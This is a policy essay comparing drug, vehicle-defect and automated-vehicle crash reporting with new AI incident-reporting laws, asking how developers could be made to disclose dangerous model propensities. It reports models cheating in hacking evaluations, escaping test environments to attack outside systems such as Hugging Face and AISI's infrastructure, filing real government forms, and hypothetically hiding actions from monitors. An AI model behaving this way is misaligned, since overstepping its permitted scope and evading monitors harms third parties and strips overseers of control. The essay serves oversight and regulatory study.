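# Drug, vehicle defect and crash reporting rules as models for disclosing dangerous AI behavior

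## AI behavioral findings and three older reporting systems

Companies in many industries have to tell the government about dangers in their own products. In the United States, drug makers report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Vehicle makers send injury claims and complaint counts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since 2021, companies that build or operate automated vehicles have also had to report crashes to NHTSA. Officials use the reports to find problems that nobody saw before the product went on sale and to decide what to investigate.

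Developers of advanced AI models have similar knowledge. While testing a model or monitoring its use, they sometimes find, often before anyone has been harmed, that it tends to deceive people, exceed the authority its users gave it, or weaken the software that monitors it. A legislature that wants to learn of such findings must decide what companies have to report, how soon and to whom. The drug and vehicle systems are the obvious place to look for answers because regulators have run them long enough for their faults to show.

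### What a propensity is

A model's *capability* is whether it can behave in a certain way at all, and its *propensity* is how readily it does so under given conditions. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never do so. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 5,874 simulated tasks, distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do if given the means.

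Propensities also differ from capabilities in how they affect performance. More capability never hurts on a task, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat a propensity as having an ideal range: an agent too averse to risk fails to act, and one not averse enough gambles. They pushed six families of models in one direction or the other and found that a propensity estimated on one set of questions predicted behavior on tasks outside that set. This matters for reporting because a tendency that appears only in the test that measured it would hardly be worth a regulator's time. The experiment used mild traits, though (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge), so it only indirectly supports measurements of deception or sabotage.

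Developers seldom put dangerous propensities into a model on purpose. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's safety assessment of a programming model, defines unsafe propensities as tendencies that "emerge without being explicitly taught" and that conflict with the model's intended use or safety standards. They tend to appear unpredictably as models grow, according to the report. Developers therefore discover them mostly by testing models and monitoring their use. A *propensity finding* is evidence, from a test or from use, that a model tends toward a dangerous behavior, whether or not harm has followed.

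### What a finding looks like

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a good example of an AI behavioral finding, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The paper covers tests of hacking skill in which a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers somewhere in a simulated computer environment. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack and how. AISI counted a run as cheating when the model took a shortcut to the goal by going outside that scope or breaking an explicit rule. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second AI system read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and labeled the violations. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples of cheating they had identified by hand to estimate how much it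 missed. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cheating.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five models were tested in 475 runs each, and all of them cheated in some runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 14.1% of runs (about 67), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8% (about 37). Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software in case it leaked the answer.

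Two further results affect what a reporting duty could rely on. The rate of cheating did not rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models. A company therefore cannot infer a model's propensity to cheat from the capability tests it already runs. It also cannot rely on asking the model, because models questioned afterwards described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

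The numbers don't establish how the same models would behave in a customer's network. The tests asked them to hack, which tends to encourage pushing at boundaries, and AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. Most propensity findings will likewise be solid counts from artificial scenarios, with an uncertain link to real-world behavior.

### From flaw to harm

Safety engineers have a vocabulary for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine industries and then adapted this vocabulary to AI in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They describe a path of four stages, illustrated below with a cheating model.

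| Stage | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Conditions or capabilities in a system that enable it to cause harm | In tests, a model breaks the rules in one run out of ten |
| Situation | A hazard in an environment where it could cause harm | A company gives that model access to its servers |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The model attacks a neighboring system and a security control stops it |
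| Harm event | An event in which the system did cause harm | The model gets in and deletes records |

A propensity finding from a laboratory is evidence of a hazard. When the developer releases the model, the hazard becomes a situation, although the model has not changed. Wei and Heim group hazards and situations as "issues", and near misses and harm events as "incidents". The practical reason for the split is that people find out about the two in different ways. People can learn of an incident from the harm or near miss itself. They discover an issue that has not yet led to either only by testing for it, so the developer, or an outside tester with access to the model, may be the only one who knows.

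Laboratory tests can produce near misses as well as hazards. During the same test program, AISI misconfigured one task and made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying. It wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI judged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. This meets Wei and Heim's definition of a near miss, so a law that classified everything from testing as a "hazard" and everything from customers as an "incident" would misclassify it.

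Drug and vehicle regulators have their own terms for points along this path. In drug safety, a *signal* is unconfirmed information that suggests a new or changed risk and deserves investigation. In US vehicle law, a *safety defect* is a flaw in a vehicle or its equipment that poses an unreasonable risk. The maker must recall a product with such a defect, even if no one has been injured. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) states that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur".

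AISI's cheating rates reliably measure behavior in a test, but they are only a signal of possible danger in use. For that signal to become the equivalent of a vehicle defect, someone has to judge the risk unreasonable. Much of the difficulty in writing a reporting duty for AI is deciding who makes that judgment and whether the report should wait for it.

### Three systems and their origins

Drug safety reporting grew out of two disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that its maker had sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required manufacturers to keep records of adverse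 events and report them promptly to FDA. An *adverse event* is a harmful medical occurrence after someone takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Manufacturers must report these events, but doctors and patients can choose whether to. The amendments also required companies testing a drug on people to keep reporting to FDA while the studies were under way, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

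Early warning reporting applies to makers of vehicles, tires and other equipment. The U.S. Congress created it in the TREAD Act of 2000, within months of a recall of 14.4 million Firestone tires. The recall came amid reports of 148 deaths, according to Bass and Thompson's *Firestone Tire Recall*. Manufacturers send NHTSA periodic data on claims, complaints and failures, in the hope that a pattern will show before anyone has proved a defect. When NHTSA asked for comments on the future rule in 2001, it stressed that the duty covers foreign as well as U.S. information. The duty also covers deaths and serious injuries allegedly caused by a defect.

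NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 and has since amended it. The agency needed no new law, because an existing statute lets it order any person to file reports. The order binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names and serves, 106 of them according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). These companies must report certain crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system was on at the time or within the 30 seconds before. The duty extends to "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver has to stay attentive. The order followed many crashes rather than a single disaster. Krisher (2021), in *U.S. agency orders automated vehicle makers to report crashes*, reported that NHTSA had sent special teams to 31 crashes involving driver assistance since 2016. Tesla's Autopilot was in use in 25 of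 them, with 10 reported deaths. Teams had also investigated the crash in which a Volvo operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Before the order, the agency had avoided regulating because it feared slowing down a technology that might save lives, a worry also raised in the debate over AI laws.

With the partial exception of drug trials, each system requires a report only after something happens outside the company, such as a patient falling ill, a customer filing a claim or a car hitting something. The 2021 order mentions not waiting for injuries, but it requires reports only of crashes. NHTSA kept the right to consider other incidents in its investigations but did not require anyone to report them.

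### What every reporting duty must specify

Gailmard and colleagues, who want a reporting system for AI, list six things that designers of such a system must specify. Each raises a separate question for propensity findings.

- **Reportable events:** what a company must report, and what it may. For AI this includes whether a test result counts as an event at all.
- **Reportable information and process:** the contents of a report and the way to file it. A rate of misbehavior means little to a reader who does not know the scenario and the number of runs.
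- **Reporting entities:** who has to report. Candidates are the developer, companies that build products on its model, and outside testers such as AISI.
- **Timeline:** how soon the report is due. A crash has a date and a tendency does not, so the law has to say on which day the clock starts.
- **Information sharing:** which officials, competitors or members of the public see the report, and what they may use it for.
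- **Penalties and protections:** what happens to a company that stays silent, and what shelter the law gives to one that speaks up.

Much of a reporting system's design depends on which events are reportable. Gailmard and colleagues see it as an advantage of adverse event reporting that an actual event triggers the report, which leaves the company less discretion than when it assesses its own risks. They would start with mandatory reports for a narrow class of severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. A propensity finding fits this scheme badly because the company has discretion over both whether to run the test and how to interpret the result.

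Penalties and protections are also awkward because a reporting system's possible aims can conflict. It can help others learn to avoid the same failure, or it can hold someone accountable for it. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because the fines used for accountability discourage the voluntary reports needed for learning.

### How an AI model differs from a drug or a car

AI companies often replace or retrain their models, sometimes within months, whereas a drug keeps the same active ingredient for as long as it is on sale. A report may therefore describe a version that customers no longer use, and a count of failures over a year may mix several versions. Automated vehicles are closer to AI in this respect, and NHTSA cited the continuing modification of driving systems through software updates as one of the safety issues behind its order. Even with frequent updates, failures can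 be hard to fix. Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from a model than a security hole is to patch. A developer may cut a cheating rate from 10% to 2% and still have something to report.

A model's behavior also depends on the wording of its instructions. *PropensityBench* gives the model two tools that accomplish the same task. The instructions warn it against one of them and describe the harm that tool would do, but the safe tool keeps returning errors, and the researchers add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. They then gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and left its function and the warnings unchanged. Sehwag and colleagues found that the score measuring the tendency to choose the forbidden tool rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Each score describes the model's propensity under its own conditions,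 so a report that gave only one would mislead. Carmakers face an easier version of this problem, because an automated driving system is designed for particular places, times of day and weather, and a crash report can state whether the car was within those limits. No comparable list could cover everything that people might type to a chatbot.

Finally, AI developers can often see a failure in the laboratory before anyone encounters it in use. This distinguishes them more from carmakers than from drug companies, which run trials before sale and have reported on them to FDA since the 1960s. How much laboratory testing catches is disputed. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the researchers behind the six-part list, argues that the most serious risks of advanced AI often emerge only after release, because testing cannot fully anticipate real use.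 The AISI results are consistent with this, since they show that testing catches some dangerous tendencies but do not measure how many it misses. However, a duty to report only after harm to a customer would have left unreported both the cheating rates AISI found and the attempt to break into its systems.

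## What AI developers must report now

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws for developers of the most advanced models, and in August 2026 the EU gained the power to enforce its own. These laws mostly apply after something has gone badly wrong, but a clause in all three state laws could require a report about a model's behavior before anyone is hurt. Anyone drafting a broader duty would probably start from that clause.

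### Three states, one definition

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model". That means a model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released it. The developer must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four things:

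- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions.

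A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

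The original text of New York's RAISE Act was broader. It required a report of any event suggesting that a model could cause "critical harm", such as a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. National Law Review also lists a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Those triggers could have covered near misses, and perhaps some test results. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this version brought key definitions into line with California's. The act now contains the same clause on deceptive models as California's law, according to the extract in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

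Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the other two laws' definitions and thresholds while also requiring independent audits. The states differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
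| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that one occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
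| Public access | Exempt from public records law | Confidential | Exempt from public records law |
| Anonymized yearly report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

The New York deadlines and reporting dates come from PolicyRisk, whose summary of the act describes the reports as confidential. The Illinois records exemption and yearly report come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the enacted law includes the 72-hour deadline and the two recipients.

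An incident report can be very short. California's form must cover the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. Other developers have no right to see them, so a company that wants to know whether a rival's model has failed in the same way must wait for the yearly report, which is anonymized and may not be specific enough to tell.

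Analysts broadly accept this approach as a beginning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, favors starting with mandatory transparency because detailed rules could not keep up with AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. It also says that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. That is harder when few events meet the definition of an incident.

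### The clause on deceptive models

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that can happen without injury or damage, so it is the closest thing in current law to a propensity trigger. It applies only if several conditions are all met, and each excludes some behavior a regulator might want to know about.

The model must use "deceptive techniques", a term SB 53 does not define. Plenty of dangerous behavior involves no deception. For example, a model could openly ignore an instruction to stop, or leave a test environment through a security hole. Even when a model has stated something false, the developer has to decide whether it did so "to subvert" controls or by mistake, which will often be unclear because language models make many mistakes.

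The deception must also be "against the frontier developer", and the controls must be the developer's own. The clause therefore doesn't cover a model that deceives a customer, switches off monitoring software the customer installed, or works against an outside tester. When a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, the controls at risk belonged to AISI, so this clause would not have required the model's developer to report the incident.

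Under the exclusion for tests, the behavior must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is narrower than a general exemption for laboratory findings. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, so the exclusion most clearly covers tests that give a model a motive and an opportunity to deceive its monitors. The exclusion would arguably not apply if a model deceived its developer's monitoring during a test of programming or hacking skill, because such a test has a different purpose.

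Some exclusion of this kind is justified because developers build these tests to provoke bad behavior. If they had to file an incident report each time a test succeeded, the burden would fall hardest on the companies that test the most, and reports of staged misbehavior would overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services. But the exclusion also leaves out much of the best evidence of a model's propensity to misbehave, because only a deliberate test lets a developer put a model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it misbehaves.

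Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The clause requires no actual harm, but this condition again depends on the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. SB 53 gives no baseline for "increased" and no method for measuring the change, and the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met. A company could discover that its model had hidden something from its monitors and conclude, in good faith, that the episode was too minor to demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

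If a developer runs 1,000 trials designed to tempt a model into concealing its actions from a monitor, and the model does so in 60 of them, the exclusion keeps this clear propensity finding out of the incident reports. If the same model, during ordinary programming work inside the company, once edits a log to hide that it disabled a monitor, that event could be reportable if the developer thinks it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause can therefore cover a single event of uncertain significance but exclude the measured rate that would help someone interpret it. California's form also suits only single events, since it asks for the date of the incident.

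### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires a periodic report, which may suit propensity findings better. It covers the developer's own use of its models, where outsiders may never see misbehavior. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing.

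These summaries have no exclusion for deliberate tests. Each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company that had measured how often its model deceives monitors would presumably use the result in that assessment. The state could then learn of the tendency within a few months, even without an incident.

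How much the state would learn is less certain. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A developer doesn't have to say which model it tested, in what scenario, or how often the model misbehaved. The duty also applies only if the company has made an assessment, and the company designs its own method. Other rules limit evasion but would probably still allow a vague summary. A large developer must follow its published framework, and no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

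The engrossed Illinois bill contains much the same quarterly duty. In both states the summaries are exempt from public records law, and officials may show them only to staff with a specific need to know.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It can be part of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tested abilities, behavior and safeguards. If the developer discovers a dangerous tendency two months after release, the transparency rule does not require an update until the developer releases its next new or substantially modified frontier model.

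### The European duty

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harms than the state laws. It requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

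The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). One death is enough, and so is serious property damage far below $1 billion. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained that it is hard to build reporting systems around them.

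"Undue delay" is also vague. The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to show compliance, sets a deadline for the initial report, counted in days from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Kind of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
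| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code covers cybersecurity breaches, which have no direct counterpart in the Act's list of harms. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines also count such breaches as serious incidents, but aren't binding. A company could therefore argue that a breach that hurt no one and destroyed little is not a serious incident.

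Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. On this reading, a developer whose model misbehaves in a test before release might owe no report, however serious the result. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues instead that the Act may cover models a company never releases. SB 53 avoids this dispute because it defines a frontier model by its training.

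Neither approach is consistently broader. California's rules clearly cover unreleased models but usually require a report only after injury or catastrophe, while the EU's require reports of lesser harms but may not cover unreleased models. The AI Act also has no equivalent of California's clause on deceptive models, so a finding that has led to no harm would be hard to fit into the Act's definition of a serious incident, even if the model were on sale.

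### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and to the AI Office. The incident was an obvious test case for the new laws because an AI system acting without instructions had broken into another company's systems.

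California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is consistent with the law's text. Two kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and the incident caused neither. The models carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion that definition requires.

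The remaining clause covers deceptive models. Its exclusion for deliberate tests of deception may not have applied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But the clause would still have required the models to deceive OpenAI, not just get past its technical barriers, and to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Models capable of escaping and attacking another company had arguably demonstrated that risk, but the state evidently did not read its law this way.

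In Europe, Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. But Fischer and Presta consider it arguable that the Act did not cover the incident, because it led to no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office does not show that the law required it to, since companies can report incidents voluntarily.

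A later case shows how an incident could escape the EU reporting duty. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", the name of a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. When the threshold is vague, the developer first decides whether to file, and the regulator may have to learn of the incident some other way before it can disagree.

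The AI Office has also sought information beyond incident reports. It sent information requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, after it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. This power is valuable because it does not depend on whether an event counts as a serious incident, but the Office can use it only when it already knows enough to ask.

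The events most relevant to a propensity duty may have happened before July. Huxiu reports that an investigation by safety experts found that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications by the models during tests in May and let training continue. If OpenAI had reported this at the time, a regulator could have asked what the communications were and whether the test environment could contain the models. None of the three state laws clearly required such a report. New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force, and California's would have required one only if the observation met every condition of the deception clause.

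OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August, after the incident, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

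As of November 30, 2026, Fischer and Presta still described California's definition as narrow, writing of models escaping their limits that "No breakout so far has clearly met that bar". The bar is essentially the same in New York and Illinois. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours in January 2027 will therefore speed up reports of a kind of event that has not clearly happened yet. In the meantime, companies have largely chosen when to disclose. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

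### The federal position

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous AI behavior. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older rules that apply to AI companies only in particular circumstances. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. A developer that sees alarming behavior in a test, with no breach, investor impact or consumer harm, may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

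Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill this gap. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would then have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

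Unlike the state laws, the bill covers dangerous capabilities, which a company can discover in a test without any harm occurring. But a finding that a model often deceives its monitors describes what the model tends to do, not just what it can do. Whether the bill would cover such a finding could depend on the reporting thresholds, which the Commerce Department would set in consultation with developers and other experts. This would let the government adjust the thresholds as it learned more, but it would also give companies a say in how much they have to report.

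The White House moved faster than Congress after an AI model submitted real visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic had asked the model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy would not load, so the model filed the real form on the department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

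The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, responded by telling developers to immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, later in October, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for these disclosures. The demand did not create a general legal duty, and more than a month later Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. Companies may comply anyway, since few would want to hide an incident from the White House after being told to disclose it. But it is hard to disclose incidents immediately without a definition of what counts as one.

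The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a definition in voluntary guidance. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises policies, controls or security measures that its operator put in place to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. Actions that an attacker directs, for instance by planting hidden instructions in material the model reads, generally do not count. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting both to the agencies.

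This definition is much closer to what a propensity duty would need than anything in the state or European laws. It does not require deception or catastrophic risk, and it applies specifically to training and evaluation, where EU coverage is most doubtful. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the Hugging Face break-in seems to fit too. But the definition still describes a single event, so a developer following the guidance could report each significant breach of its controls during a test without stating how many runs it had carried out. Its reports would then not show how often the model behaves that way.

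## Whether to require reports before harm occurs

US drug law already requires companies to report some laboratory findings of danger before anyone gets hurt. To test a new drug on people, a company must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with FDA. While the trials run, the company (the "sponsor") must report animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if every patient in the trial is well. This is the closest the older systems come to a duty to report propensity findings. When FDA wrote the current rule, it had to answer objections that AI companies would probably raise too.

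### Laboratory findings during drug trials

eCFR's *IND safety reporting* gives the text of the rule, 21 CFR 312.32. A sponsor must send FDA, and every doctor who is testing the drug, four kinds of information:

- **Suspected reactions:** a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, if there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it.
- **Other human studies:** findings that suggest a significant risk, including findings from an analysis that pools several studies.
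- **Animal and in vitro tests:** findings that suggest a significant risk to people, such as evidence that the drug causes cancer or birth defects, or damages organs at about the dose people would receive. (In vitro tests use cells or tissue outside a living body.)
- **Higher rates:** a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction over the rate the sponsor had listed.

Drug sponsors must report laboratory findings regardless of who ran the test. They must also review safety information from any source, including foreign regulators and unpublished papers. An equivalent duty for AI would cover findings by AISI or a university as well as the developer's own.

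Almost any bad result might "suggest a significant risk", so the rule includes a practical test. A reportable finding would ordinarily lead to a safety-related change in the trial's plan, its consent form, the brochure that describes the drug's known risks to trial doctors, or another part of how the trial is run. Routine updates to the brochure don't count.

FDA adopted this wording after dropping a vaguer proposal. In 2003 it had suggested that sponsors report any information "sufficient to consider" changing how they gave people the drug. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) records commenters' objection that sponsors consider changes throughout a trial and often decide that none are needed. Another commenter complained that the proposal, read literally, would require urgent reports of favorable findings, since these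 also affect the balance of benefit and risk.

Some commenters wanted to report only findings that had led to a change. The final rule instead refers to findings that would ordinarily lead to one, so as worded, it still requires a report from a sponsor that sees evidence of cancer and changes nothing. FDA's explanation is less clear, because at one point it describes a reportable finding as one that "results in" a change.

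The most familiar objections concerned in vitro tests. Companies said that these tests were often exploratory and that nobody could interpret many of the results until animal or human data arrived. They warned that a wider duty would overwhelm FDA with uninformative reports and might deter companies from running the tests at all. FDA replied that a sponsor would report an in vitro finding only after determining that it suggested a significant risk to people. Sponsors generally don't need to wait for a final study report, and they don't necessarily have to replicate a finding before reporting it. FDA would not expect anyone to repeat a long-term cancer study, for example, though the validity of the animal model affects how strong the evidence is.

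This answer deals with the flood of reports better than with the deterrence. It also gives the sponsor a lot of discretion, especially because the 15-day deadline for these reports starts only when the sponsor makes its determination. FDA's draft guidance from June 2021 tells sponsors to judge whether a laboratory finding is "too preliminary to interpret without replication or further investigation", and a company that dislikes a result can usually find a reason to call it preliminary.

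The guidance suggests that sponsors keep records of their analyses of serious adverse events across a whole trial, including events they decided not to report. If FDA later disagrees with a decision, it will look mainly at the sponsor's process and reasoning. Sponsors may also set thresholds in advance that would lead to a report if exceeded. The December 2025 FDA notice announcing the final guidance lists no changes concerning laboratory findings.

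The 2010 rule also reduced some reporting. FDA believed that sponsors had been reporting serious adverse events even when they had little reason to suspect the drug, which could delay the discovery of real signals. It therefore asked for stronger evidence of causation in individual cases, but added urgent reports of pooled analyses and increased rates. A regulator can evidently ask for more reports of findings while cutting reports of individual events.

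### The same test for an AI model

For an AI model, the test would be whether a finding would ordinarily lead a developer to delay or restrict the model's release, limit its access, or strengthen its safeguards. The draft guidance names five common responses to a significant risk in a drug trial, and each has a rough counterpart for AI models.

| Response in a drug trial | Counterpart for a model |
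|---|---|
| Revise the consent form immediately | Warn customers and correct the system card |
| Monitor patients more closely | Have people or software review more of the model's actions |
| Change who can join the trial | Restrict which customers, tools or systems the model can reach |
| Stop enrolling patients | Pause the release, or stop expanding internal use |
| Consider ending the trial | Consider withdrawing the model |

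In the earlier example, a model concealed its actions from a monitor in 60 of 1,000 trials. Few responsible developers would let such a model run unsupervised on their own servers, so the finding would be reportable. But California's law does not require developers to report it, because the trials were designed to elicit deception.

Drug law has a similar but much narrower exclusion. When a trial is designed to compare death rates, the sponsor ordinarily reports deaths as the trial's plan describes instead of filing an urgent report for each one, since deaths are the outcome being measured. The sponsor must still file an urgent report for a death that the drug appears to have caused, such as one from a severe allergic reaction. California's clause excludes both individual staged deceptions and the rate at which they occur. An AI law could instead follow drug law by excusing developers from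 reporting each staged deception while requiring them to report a rate that would change how they use the model.

The brochure is also useful as a baseline. A reaction counts as "unexpected" if the brochure doesn't list it, lists it only in a milder or less specific form, or mentions it only as something that happens with similar drugs. A system card could serve the same purpose. A developer would not have to report the same known tendency every month, but it could not avoid a first report by saying that all language models sometimes cheat. If the card gave a cheating rate of 2% and a later test found 10%, the developer would have to report the increase. This only works if system cards contain rates and the two tests are similar enough to compare.

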